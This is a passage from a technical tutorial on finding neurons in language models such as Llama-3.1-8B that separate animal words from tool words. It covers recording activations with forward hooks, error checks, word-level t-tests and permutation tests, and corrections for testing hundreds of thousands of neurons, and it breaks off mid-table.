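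Averaging over a word's tokens lowers a neuron's peak activation when the word is split. If a neuron reaches 0 at "screw" and 4.0 at "driver", its mean for "screwdriver" is 2.0, while a value of 4.0 at the single token "hammer" is unchanged. If more tool names than animal names are split, this creates a difference between the categories that has nothing to do with their meaning. Reading only the last token could also create such a difference, since endings such as "-er" and "driver" may be more common among the tool names.

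The sentence's last token is the target itself in the running example, unless the researcher adds a full stop. But in "The horse that my uncle bought last spring has gone lame", the last token is "lame", nine words after the target, "horse". The model may have carried some information about the horse that far, but the activation there will mainly reflect "lame" and the tokens that could follow it. The last token is therefore better suited to classifying whole sentences than to studying single words.

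Using only single-token target words avoids all these difficulties, which is the main reason to accept the shorter word lists that result. Words that split into several tokens are still useful for a second run. If a neuron found with single-token tool names also responds at the last token of "screwdriver", it probably isn't responding to a particular token.

### Recording with forward hooks

A forward hook is a small function that runs whenever the model reaches a certain component. PyTorch, the software that runs most open models, also has pre-hooks, which run just before the component does and receive its input. A pre-hook on each down-projection therefore receives *h*. In outline, for Llama and one sentence at a time:

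```python
captured, rows = {}, []

def save_input(layer):
    def hook(module, inputs):
        h = inputs[0]                      # 1 x tokens x 14,336
        captured[layer] = h[0, target].float().cpu().clone()
    return hook

for layer, block in enumerate(model.model.layers):
    block.mlp.down_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(save_input(layer))

model.eval()
for prefix, word in stimuli:               # prefix ends with a space
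    enc = tokenizer(prefix + word, return_tensors="pt",
                    return_offsets_mapping=True)
    spans = enc.pop("offset_mapping")[0].tolist()
    start, end = len(prefix), len(prefix) + len(word)
    inside = [i for i, (s, e) in enumerate(spans)
              if s < end and e > start]
    target = inside[-1]                    # last token of the word
    captured.clear()
    with torch.no_grad():
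        model(**enc)
    rows.append(torch.stack([captured[l] for l in range(32)]))

activations = torch.stack(rows)            # 400 x 32 x 14,336
```

For GPT-2, the hook goes on `c_proj` in each of the model's 12 layers instead. The script clears `captured` before each sentence. Otherwise, if a hook failed to run, the script would reuse the previous sentence's values without warning.

Specialised libraries provide access to the same vectors by name. In TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the internals of language models, the *gated_mlp module* calls the gate's output `hook_pre`, the up-projection's output `hook_pre_linear` and the down-projection's input, which holds the neuron activations, `hook_post`. These three hooks run only in the library's compatibility mode. Outside it, only the input and output of the whole block are available, and the output contains the 4,096 coordinates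 of *y* rather than the neuron activations.

#### Storage

The activations for the running example take up little space:

$$400 \times 458{,}752 \times 4\ \text{bytes} = 734{,}003{,}200\ \text{bytes} \approx 734\ \text{MB}$$

At four bytes per value, the size of a standard 32-bit number, saving all 400 values per neuron takes 734 MB. Saving every token position would take about 7.3 GB at ten tokens per sentence, so the hook keeps only the target. Averaging over the ten frames before saving would reduce the file to 73 MB, but the researcher could no longer check whether a result holds in each frame, so it's worth keeping all 400 values. The file should also record each row's word, category, frame, token index and number of tokens.

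#### Precision

The model needs far more memory than the activations. Its eight billion parameters take up about 32 GB at 32 bits each, or 16 GB at 16 bits. Many people therefore run Llama in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 2 and 4, it can represent only multiples of 1/64, so an activation of 2.01 becomes either 2.00 or 2.016. Similar rounding errors occur throughout the model and accumulate over the layers.

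For a first search this is usually acceptable, because the neurons of interest should have differences much larger than the rounding error. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* took the more careful option of loading models of up to 13 billion parameters at 32 bits. That rules out FlashAttention-2, a popular way of speeding up attention, which supports only 16-bit formats according to the Hugging Face documentation for Llama 2. In either case, the script should convert the saved activations to 32 bits before computing means and variances, though this can't restore digits already lost to rounding.

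Rounding can also depend on how many sentences the model processes at once and how long they are. If all the animal sentences run in one batch and all the tool sentences in another, the activations for the two categories could differ slightly because of rounding alone. Mixing the categories within each batch prevents this.

Raw activations are hard to compare between layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how large an activation had to be to rank among the strongest at a token, and in the Qwen 3 models this threshold grew about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones. A difference of 0.5 between the activations for animals and tools could therefore be large in layer 3 but negligible in layer 30.

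### Errors and the checks that expose them

Most of these checks take a few lines of code, and about 20 sentences are enough for those that need a second run.

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| The script saved the MLP block's output instead of its neurons | Print the shape. The last dimension should be 14,336, not 4,096. |
| The script saved the gate or the up-projection | Pass the saved vector through the down-projection and compare the result with the block's output. They match only if the vector is *h*. |
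| The script saved GPT-2's pre-activations | Find the lowest value in the file. After GELU it can't be below −0.17. |
| The index points to the wrong token | Decode the token at every recorded index and print it next to the target word, for all 400 sentences. |
| There are two start-of-sequence tokens, or none | Decode a whole sentence, including its special tokens. |
| Padding has moved the target or changed its activations | Run the same sentences singly and in a batch, and compare the activations. |
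| A hook did not run | Count the saved vectors after each sentence. There should be 32. |
| Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is still on | Run one sentence twice. The activations should be identical. |
| 16-bit rounding affects the result | Repeat some sentences at 32 bits and compare the changes with the differences between categories. |
| The rows no longer match their labels, for example after sorting by length | Pick rows at random, run their sentences again and compare. |

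Activations from single and batched runs will rarely be identical, because of rounding. To judge whether a discrepancy is too large, the researcher can compare it with the difference in activations between two unrelated words in the same frame. Discrepancies from rounding should be a small fraction of that difference, whereas an indexing error produces discrepancies of about the same size.

The decoding check catches the most errors for the least effort, but it has to use the same token IDs that went into the model. If the script tokenizes the sentence again for the check with slightly different settings, all 400 tokens can look right even though the saved activations come from the word before the target.

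## Running the t-test on one neuron

Each neuron now has 400 recorded activations, one per sentence, with 200 at animal words and 200 at tool words. Every word occurs in ten sentences, so the researcher should first average the ten activations for each word, then run a t-test comparing the 20 animal averages with the 20 tool averages. Running the test on the individual activations produces far too many false positives, because it treats the ten activations for the same word as independent.

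### The formulas and a worked neuron

Take an invented neuron. Its 20 animal averages have a mean of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 0.80, and its 20 tool averages have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The t statistic divides the difference between the two means by its standard error, which estimates how much the difference would vary if the researcher had picked other words. Student's version assumes that both categories have the same variance and pools the two estimates:

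$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_T}{s_p\sqrt{1/n_A + 1/n_T}}, \qquad s_p^2 = \frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2 + (n_T-1)s_T^2}{n_A+n_T-2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean, $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of words, with subscripts A for animals and T for tools. The pooled variance is (0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.50, so $s_p$ is 0.71, the standard error is 0.224 and t = 0.60/0.224 = 2.68. The test has 20 + 20 − 2 = 38 degrees of freedom, which determine how large t must be to count as unusual.

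Welch's version keeps the variances separate:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_T}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_T^2/n_T}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{(s_A^2/n_A + s_T^2/n_T)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1} + \dfrac{(s_T^2/n_T)^2}{n_T-1}}$$

When the two lists have equal length, t is the same in both versions of the test, and only the degrees of freedom ν differ. For this neuron, ν is about 35 instead of 38, and both versions give a two-sided p-value of about 0.01.

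Cohen's d divides the difference by the pooled standard deviation instead of the standard error:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_T}{s_p} = \frac{0.60}{0.71} = 0.85$$

For two lists of n words each, t equals d times √(n/2). Doubling each list to 40 words would raise t to about 3.8 if the means and standard deviations stayed the same, but d would still be 0.85. So d is better for comparing neurons across studies that use different numbers of words.

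Statisticians disagree about whether Student's or Welch's t-test should be the default. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend Welch's, because it controls false positives better when the variances differ and loses little when they don't. De Winter replies, in the data published with *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, that groups with different variances but equal means are rare in practice, since a difference in means usually comes with differences in variance and skewness.

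The choice between Student's and Welch's test hardly matters with 20 words in each list, but it can matter when the lists differ in length. Suppose the researcher had found only 10 usable animal words and 30 tool words, with the same means and standard deviations as before. Student's test would give t = 2.52 and p = 0.016, while Welch's would give t = 2.18 and p = 0.049. Student's p-value is too small here because the shorter list is also the more variable one. Welch's is the safer default for a script that tests hundreds of thousands of neurons without anyone checking their variances.

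### Why 200 sentences are not 200 observations

Both tests assume that the observations within a category are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Ten sentences that end in "hammer" break this assumption, because if the neuron activates strongly at "hammer" in one frame, it probably will in the other nine too. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, use an imaginary test of two cat foods to explain the problem. The researcher weighs 56 meals, but only seven cats eat them, and a greedy cat eats a lot at every meal.

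The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strong the dependence is. It is the share of the variance within a category that comes from differences between words. With *m* sentences per word, we can estimate ρ from *B*, which is *m* times the variance of the word averages, and *W*, which is the variance among a word's sentences, averaged over words.

$$\rho = \frac{B - W}{B + (m-1)W}$$

For the invented neuron, let *W* be 0.122. *B* is 10 × 0.50 = 5.0, which gives ρ = 0.8. The design effect then shows by how much the sentence-level test understates the variance of a category mean:

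$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.8 = 8.2$$

The 200 animal sentences carry only about as much information as 24 independent ones (200 / 8.2 ≈ 24). Treating all 200 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √8.2, or about 2.9. This raises the neuron's t from 2.68 to about 7.7 and lowers its p-value from 0.01 to less than one in a billion.

Neurons with no real preference also pass the sentence-level test too often. If ρ is 0.8, a neuron whose true averages for animals and tools are equal has about a 50% chance of passing at the 5% level. With 100 frames instead of ten, the chance rises to about 83%. Finding that half of a model's neurons distinguish animals from tools is therefore a strong sign of this mistake. Checking the degrees of freedom is even quicker. A test on words should have 38 or slightly fewer, while a test on sentences will have up to 398.

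The inflation matters even if the researcher only wants to rank the neurons and keep the top few hundred, because it differs from neuron to neuron. At ρ = 0.1 the sentence-level t is 1.4 times too large, compared with 2.9 times at ρ = 0.8. Ranking by the inflated t therefore favours neurons whose activation depends heavily on the particular word, which are the ones most likely to be word detectors.

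By the same arithmetic, adding words helps more than adding frames. For the invented neuron, an unlimited number of frames would raise the expected t only from 2.68 to about 2.72. Using the same 400 sentences for 80 words in five frames would raise it to about 3.7.

### Three remedies

Averaging by word is the simplest remedy. The following code does this for one neuron, then runs a permutation test on the same averages:

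```python
import numpy as np
from scipy import stats

x = activations[:, layer, neuron].numpy()      # 400 values
words = np.array(word_of_row)                  # 400 labels
mean_of = {w: x[words == w].mean() for w in set(words)}
a = np.array([mean_of[w] for w in animals])    # 20 values
b = np.array([mean_of[w] for w in tools])      # 20 values
t, p = stats.ttest_ind(a, b, equal_var=False)  # Welch

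rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
pool, observed, count = np.concatenate([a, b]), abs(a.mean() - b.mean()), 0
for _ in range(10_000):
    s = rng.permutation(pool)
    count += abs(s[:20].mean() - s[20:].mean()) >= observed
p_perm = (count + 1) / 10_001
```

The permutation test shuffles the labels "animal" and "tool" among the 40 words and counts how often the shuffled lists differ by at least as much as the real ones. All ten sentences for a word must get the same label. Shuffling the labels of the 400 sentences separately would split the "hammer" sentences between the categories and repeat the error of treating sentences with the same word as independent.

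A mixed model is a regression that estimates the variation between words and between frames along with the difference between categories. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistics language R that Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) introduce in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, the model for this design would be:

```r
activation ~ category + (1 | word) + (1 + category | frame)
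```

The first bracket gives each word its own baseline. The second gives each frame its own baseline and its own difference between animals and tools. Because every word occurs in every frame, a model with only the word term would return the same t as Student's test on the word averages. The mixed model is worth using because it also lets the category difference vary by frame. Without that, a difference that two or three odd frames produce could look like a general one. Barr and colleagues found in simulations that leaving out such terms can cause very high false-positive rates, and they recommend including every one that the design allows.

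Fitting 458,752 mixed models is slow, and some of the fits will fail. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) fitted far fewer in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, which re-examines a claim that language models do worse on reworded school maths problems, and several of their fits still did not converge. The data were 100 original questions and 50 variants of each. To deal with the failed fits, they drew 2,000 new samples of whole question templates, with replacement, and refitted the model to each. Only 8 of the 20 language models they tested showed a significant change in accuracy.

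Word averages are enough for a first search. A mixed model is more useful afterwards, for the few dozen neurons the researcher wants to make claims about. Using one sentence per word, as *Topoformer* does, also avoids the problem, but then the researcher can't separate the effect of a word from that of its sentence.

### Clark's argument and the replies

Psychologists made the same mistake for decades in experiments on language, treating the participants as a sample of people but the words as if no others existed. Herbert Clark named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973, building on a 1964 paper by Coleman. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell the thought experiment central to the fallacy in *Can We Count on LLMs?*

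Two researchers compare how well people handle nouns and verbs, when in fact there is no difference. The first believes that nouns are easier, and the second believes that verbs are. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests them on many people. By luck, the first researcher's nouns are slightly easier than her verbs, and the second researcher's verbs are slightly easier than his nouns. With enough participants, both differences become significant, so each has firm evidence for a false claim. Both results are correct for the words tested and would come out the same with new participants, but they don't hold for nouns and verbs in general.

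For a neuron, frames take the place of participants. If two researchers ran the sentence-level test on the same neuron with different lists of 20 animals and 20 tools, one could report a significant preference for animals and the other for tools, even though the neuron has no overall preference. With ρ = 0.8 and ten frames, this would happen for about one such neuron in eight.

Language models seem sensitive to the choice of words. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often a word occurred in a list of 20. It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials when the words were "mango" and "peach", but in only 29.6% when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra". This experiment tested the model's answers rather than its neurons, but testing only fruit words would have given a misleading estimate of how well the model counts.

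Clark's own solution combined two tests, one across participants and one across words. Adapted to neurons, the test across frames takes the difference between animals and tools in each of the ten frames and asks whether the average of those ten differences is far from zero. Squaring a t statistic gives an F statistic, so the two tests yield F₁ (frames) and F₂ (words), which combine as

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

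If the invented neuron has t = 6.0 across frames, F₁ is 36 and F₂ is 7.2, so min F′ is 6.0. That corresponds to a t of 2.45 and a p-value of about 0.02, which is slightly weaker evidence than the test on words alone gives. Min F′ cannot exceed the smaller of F₁ and F₂, so a large effect across frames can't make up for a weak one across words.

Forster and Dickinson (1976) checked these statistics by simulation in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when words differ little from one another, so it misses real effects. According to Barr and colleagues, many psychologists thought min F′ too strict and settled for requiring F₁ and F₂ each to be significant.

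Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected that Clark never recommended this, and that two significant tests do not guarantee that a result generalizes. They also argued that many experiments need no separate test across words, because matching or counterbalancing the words already controls for differences between them. The argument is strongest for counterbalancing, where every word appears in both conditions. If half the participants read "horse" in capitals and the other half read it in lower case, anything peculiar to "horse" affects both conditions equally.

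An experimenter cannot counterbalance animal and tool words, because a word like "horse" belongs to only one of the two categories. Matching the lists on properties such as frequency and length removes only the differences that come from those properties. Two matched words can still produce very different activations because of properties that were not matched, so the test across words is necessary however good the lists are.

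Another reply is that the words may really be fixed, as they are when a category is small enough to test in full. A researcher who compares the twelve months with the seven days of the week has tested every member of both, so there are no other words to generalize to. Such categories are exceptions. Baayen and colleagues point out that the words in an experiment are nearly always a sample, since no list covers a whole language.

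This method takes its design from brain imaging, which had the same problem much later. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, wrote that the field's statistical models universally failed to allow for variation between stimuli. The field's conclusions therefore applied, strictly speaking, only to the exact faces or words in each study. A researcher who copies the analysis of a localizer study may well copy this flaw.

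### How activations are distributed

The t-test works best when the word averages roughly follow a bell curve. For many neurons they don't, because the activations are close to zero for most words and large for a few.

A simple case shows how the test behaves. Suppose a neuron has an activation of zero at all 20 animal words and at most of the tool words, and the same large activation at the remaining *k* tools. With *n* tool words, its t statistic (tools minus animals) is

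$$t = \sqrt{\frac{(n-1)\,k}{n-k}}$$

In the test on word averages, a neuron that responds only to "hammer" gets a t of exactly 1 whether its activation is 0.4 or 400, because a larger activation raises the mean and the standard error by the same factor. This test therefore rejects single-word neurons without a separate check. In the sentence-level test, the same neuron responds in 10 of 200 sentences and gets t = 3.2, and with 100 frames it would get 10.3.

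With *k* between 1 and 10, the p-values compare as follows:

| Tool words with a large activation | t | p, Welch's test | p, permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 2.18 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| 5 of 20 | 2.52 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| 10 of 20 | 4.36 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

The permutation p-values are exact. With four responding words, a random shuffle puts all four in the same list 10.6% of the time, so Welch's test overstates the evidence. The two tests nearly agree once half the tools respond.

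The t-test is still reliable under moderate skew when the two lists are equally long and skewed in the same direction, because the skew largely cancels in the difference between their means. It becomes unreliable when a few words produce most of the variance. To find neurons with this problem, the researcher can remove the word with the largest absolute average activation and recompute t. If t changes a lot, the p-value needs to be confirmed with a permutation test.

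#### Neurons that never fire

Some neurons have no large activations at all. *Neurons in Large Language Models* examined OPT, an older family of open models from Meta. OPT's MLPs use ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons stayed at zero throughout a varied collection of over 20 million tokens. These "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network. They may still respond to something extremely rare. A set of 400 short sentences will leave many more neurons inactive than 20 million tokens do.

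Silent ReLU neurons can cause a ranking error that is easy to miss. Both means and both variances are zero, so t is zero divided by zero, which NumPy stores as NaN ("not a number") and sorts to the end of a list. If the script sorts by t and then reverses the order to put the largest first, the silent neurons appear first.

Llama's neurons are almost never at exactly zero, so they don't produce NaN, but they can produce a convincing result from negligible activations, which is worse. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by the same positive factor changes neither t nor d, so a neuron that varies between 0.0001 and 0.0003 can look as selective as one that varies between 1 and 3, even if the researcher requires a large d. The researcher should also record each neuron's largest absolute activation and set aside neurons for which it is tiny compared with others in the same layer.

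The same study of OPT found 5,351 neurons in the 66-billion-parameter model that respond to one to five tokens and almost nothing else. Each neuron's tokens were mostly variants of a single word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. Testing "hammer" and "Hammer" as two separate tools would therefore count one word twice.

### Rank tests

A rank test replaces each activation with its position when all the activations are sorted by size. The usual one for two groups is the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, or Mann–Whitney test. It is based on how often a randomly chosen tool word has a higher activation than a randomly chosen animal word, which is 50% of the time if the neuron doesn't distinguish them. Emory University's *Comparing Means (Independent Samples)* recommends the rank-sum test over Welch's test when the variances differ and the samples are not both large.

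The rank-based test does best when one extreme value hides a consistent difference between the categories. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 1.0 for all the tools and near 0.5 for 19 of the animals, but 10.5 for "goat". Both categories then average about 1.0, so t is about zero. In the ranking, "goat" is only one word at the top, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.000001 with the usual normal approximation, or an even smaller one if computed exactly. The neuron still may not be a tool neuron, since its strongest response by far is to an animal.

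Rank tests give full weight to meaningless differences near zero. A GELU neuron that is closed for every word might output −0.004 for tools and −0.046 for animals. Every tool then ranks above every animal, and the result is as significant as it could be with 40 words. Similarly, if a neuron has large activations for five tools and is close to zero for the other 35 words, the order of those 35 can decide the result.

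Tests that compare averages or ranks will miss a neuron whose value is +2 for half the tools, −2 for the other half and 0 for animals. De Winter suggests the Anderson–Darling and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare entire distributions and would detect this neuron. They also detect differences in spread alone, so researchers should check the actual values before calling a neuron selective based on a significant result.

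For most searches, it makes sense to run Welch's test on every neuron and a permutation test on the candidates. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, which is too large for the stricter thresholds that so many tests require. Candidates therefore need more shuffles, and there are enough distinct ones available because 40 words can be split into two lists of 20 in about 138 billion ways.

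### One-sided tests, absolute values and pairs

A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction. A one-sided test checks only whether the neuron's mean activation is higher for one category, such as animals, and halves the p-value when the difference is in that direction. The invented neuron's p-value would fall from 0.011 to about 0.005. The researcher has to choose the direction before looking at the data, because running one-sided tests in both directions and keeping any neuron that passes either one doubles the false positives.

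A one-sided test makes little sense for a gated model like Llama, because the sign of a neuron's activations is arbitrary. A test for higher activations on animal words would miss a neuron whose activation is −3 on animal words and 0 on all other words.

Taking absolute values before the test avoids this difficulty. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did so in their search for units that respond to grammar. They ran Welch's test on the absolute activations of residual-stream coordinates and kept the 1% with the greatest t. This changes the question from whether a unit's value differs to whether its distance from zero differs:

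| Invented neuron | Animals | Tools | Difference in means | Difference in mean absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative for animals | −3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Mixed signs for tools | 0 | +2 or −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Opposite signs | +1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 0 |

The third neuron separates the categories perfectly, adding its output vector for animals and subtracting it for tools. A search that uses only absolute activations would miss it. Since the script saved signed activations, the researcher can test both signed and absolute values, which doubles the number of comparisons. Keeping the largest t instead of the largest absolute t makes the search one-sided, so it finds only neurons with stronger activations in one of the two conditions.

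If the sentences are minimal pairs, a paired test is usually better. It subtracts the tool activation from the animal activation within each pair and tests whether the average difference is zero:

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_D^2 = s_A^2 + s_T^2 - 2r\,s_A s_T$$

$\bar{D}$ is the average difference, $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and r is the correlation between the two members of a pair. The test has n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 pairs and the invented neuron's means and standard deviations, r = 0.5 would give t = 3.7 and a p-value of about 0.001. At r = 0, t would be 2.68, the same as without pairing, but the p-value would be slightly higher, at 0.015, because the test has only 19 degrees of freedom.

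The activations within a pair are correlated mostly because the two words share a sentence. If each pair has its own sentence, one that raises the neuron's activation at "pony" probably raises it at "ladder" too, and subtracting one activation from the other removes that effect. In the running example, every word's average already covers the same ten frames, so pairing "horse" with "hammer" would help little. If the differences are very skewed, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the rank-based alternative to the paired t-test.

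Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested their minimal pairs as two unpaired sets. When r is positive, this makes t too small, especially for units whose activations vary a lot from sentence to sentence, even if the differences within pairs are consistent. This mattered less in their study because they ranked units and checked the selection on other sentences, without relying on p-values.

### What the p-value means in a deterministic model

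In most experiments, measuring the same thing twice gives slightly different results, and the p-value accounts for this noise. But a language model with dropout switched off gives the same activations every time, apart from rounding, so running the sentences again would not make the neuron's difference of 0.60 for these 40 words in these ten frames any more certain.

Models usually choose each next token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) treats this randomness as a separate source of variation and warns against judging a prompt by a single output. The activation at the target word doesn't vary in this way, because the model computes it before generating any text.

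The study could have used different words and frames. The p-value of 0.01 means that if the neuron's average were the same over all suitable animal words as over all suitable tool words, about 1% of random choices of 20 and 20 would show a difference at least this large. It is not the probability that the neuron has no preference. It also can't be used to draw conclusions about other models, or about the same model retrained from a different starting point, because the study sampled words but used only one model.

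The researcher did not draw the suitable words at random, but kept single-token, singular, unambiguous names and matched them on frequency, so the result extends at most to other words of that kind. There may be few of these. If English had only 60 such animal names and 60 such tool names, the test would already include a third of each, and the true standard error would be about 18% smaller than the formula gives. The population of frames is harder to define. Anyone can write another ten, but they will probably resemble the first ten more than they resemble the sentences in a novel or a repair manual.

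## Selecting neurons across all layers

If no neuron in Llama-3.1-8B distinguished animals from tools, about 5% of the 458,752 tests, or 22,900, would still give p-values below 0.05. If the tests were independent, the highest-ranked of these false positives would typically have an absolute t of about 5.7 and an absolute Cohen's d of about 1.8, which is a large effect. The researcher therefore needs a selection rule that accounts for the number of tests.

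### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest rule is to divide the accepted error rate by the number of tests. In the running example, 0.05/458,752 gives a threshold of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole model at or below 5%. A researcher who tests both signed and absolute activations has to divide by 917,504 instead.

With 20 words per category, a neuron needs an absolute t of about 6.5 to pass, or a d of about 2. The worked neuron from the previous section has a t of 2.68 and a p-value of 0.011 when tested on word averages, so it fails. When tested on 200 sentences per category, its t is about 7.7 and it passes, because the threshold with 398 degrees of freedom is about 5.4. Bonferroni correction can't fix a test that treats sentences as independent. If words accounted for 80% of the variance within each category for every neuron, and no neuron had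 a real preference, roughly 30,000 neurons would still pass.

Bonferroni also misses many real differences. With 20 words per category, a neuron whose true d is 1 has less than a 1% chance of passing, and even one whose true d is 2 fails slightly more often than it passes. With 40 words per category, the chance for a true d of 1 rises to about 11%. A neuron that responds equally to some of the 20 tools and to nothing else must respond to at least 16 of them to pass using Welch's test. The rule also relies on p-values being accurate to about one in ten million, which is hard to achieve with only 40 averages, one per word, that may be heavily skewed.

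### Controlling the false discovery rate

A researcher who plans to check every selected neuron can tolerate a few false positives. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among the selected results instead of the chance of having any. A search for neurons is similar to one of their examples, screening chemicals for possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the later tests.

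Their procedure has four steps, where *m* is the number of tests and *q* is the acceptable false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank *i* with (*i*/*m*) × *q*.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than this number.
4. Select the result at that rank and all those above it in the list, including any that missed their own thresholds.

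Benjamini and Hochberg applied it to 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. The five smallest p-values were:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |

Three results are significant under the Bonferroni correction and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The fourth is the difference in deaths, which the trial's paper had already reported as a finding without any correction.

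The threshold depends on how many neurons have small p-values. If 2,000 neurons have p-values of 0.0002 or less, they all pass, because 2,000/458,752 × 0.05 is about 0.00022. A p-value near that threshold corresponds to a t of about 4.1 and a d of about 1.3. The researcher should expect no more than 100 of the 2,000 to be false positives. The neuron in the worked example would pass only if about 100,000 neurons, more than a fifth of those in the model, had p-values as small as its own.

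If no neuron differs between the categories, every selected neuron is a false positive, so the procedure must return an empty list at least 95% of the time. But Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, and neurons are not independent, since all the neurons in a layer receive the same residual stream. If some irrelevant property happens to be more common among the 20 tools than among the animals, thousands of neurons that respond to it may pass together. The false discovery rate is an average over all the word lists the researcher could have drawn, so with an unlucky word list, far more than 5% of the selected neurons can be false positives. A stricter version that works under any kind of dependence divides every threshold by about 13.6 for this many tests.

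### The maximum-t permutation test

To find how large the largest t in the model gets by chance, the researcher shuffles the category labels of the 40 words as before, but recomputes t for every neuron and records only the largest absolute value. After many shuffles, the researcher sets the same threshold for every neuron, at the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains that one number per shuffle is enough because at least one false positive occurs if and only if the maximum exceeds the threshold.

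```python
# X: 40 x 458,752 word averages; animals in rows 0-19, tools in rows 20-39
def abs_t(X, order):
    a, b = X[order[:20]], X[order[20:]]
    se = np.sqrt((a.var(0, ddof=1) + b.var(0, ddof=1)) / 20)
    return np.abs(a.mean(0) - b.mean(0)) / se

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
observed = abs_t(X, np.arange(40))
maxima = [observed.max()]
maxima += [abs_t(X, rng.permutation(40)).max() for _ in range(999)]
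selected = observed > np.quantile(maxima, 0.95)
```

Every neuron gets the same shuffle, which preserves the correlations between neurons. If a thousand neurons have nearly identical activations, Bonferroni corrects for a thousand tests, but here their t statistics rise and fall together, so they count as roughly one. The threshold is therefore usually below 6.5, though by how much depends on the model and the words. *PERMUTOOLS*, which describes a software package for such tests, also recommends this correction because it is less likely than Bonferroni to miss real effects.

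The code includes the unshuffled labels among the 1,000 arrangements, as Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) recommend in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.001, which is enough because it is already corrected for the number of neurons. Running a separate permutation test for each neuron with a Bonferroni correction would take over nine million shuffles. Winkler and colleagues also recommend a statistic that doesn't depend on the scale of measurement. Activations tend to be larger in the late layers, so those layers could set the threshold for the whole model if the researcher recorded the largest difference in means instead of the largest t.

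Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for a first list of candidates because it misses fewer neurons. The maximum-t test is better for a claim about a particular neuron, such as "neuron 5,000 in layer 12 distinguishes animals from tools".

### Taking the top 1%

Many studies keep a fixed share of the units instead of using p-values. Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept the 1% of units with the highest t-values, as do studies of the language network in large language models. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) scores feed-forward neurons by how unevenly their activity is spread over languages and keeps the most language-specific 1% to 5%. It first filters out weakly active neurons, using percentile cut-offs that adjust to each model.

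In the running example, the top 1% is 4,587 neurons, whether or not any of them is selective. If none is, the lowest t on the list will still be about 2.7, so every neuron on it will have a d of at least about 0.86.

| Rule | Absolute t needed in the running example | Result if no neuron differs |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | 2.0 | About 22,900 neurons |
| Bonferroni | 6.5 | Usually none |
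| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4.1 if it selects 2,000 neurons | Usually none |
| Maximum-t test | Set by the shuffles, usually below 6.5 | Usually none |
| Top 1% | About 2.7 if no neuron differs | 4,587 neurons |

Selecting a fixed share of neurons is useful for ablation experiments that compare equally large sets. But the researcher chooses the size of the list, so it doesn't measure how many selective neurons a model has. One remedy is to repeat the selection with shuffled labels and compare the t statistics at the cut-off.

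Another is to apply a fixed criterion to a model with random weights. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model trained mainly on Tamil, counts an MLP neuron as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations occur in Tamil-script passages. In Google's Gemma 4 E2B, 14% of neurons met this criterion, compared with 2.5% when the model's weights were random. Activations differ between tokens even in an untrained network, so a criterion based on a few peak activations will select some neurons that have learned nothing.

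### Why significance is not enough

The table shows how the smallest difference that can pass a Bonferroni-corrected significance test shrinks as the word lists grow. The last column gives the chance that a random word from the category with the higher mean has a higher activation than a random word from the other category, assuming activations in both are normally distributed with equal variance.

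| Words per category | Absolute t needed | d needed | Chance of a higher activation |
|---|---|---|---|
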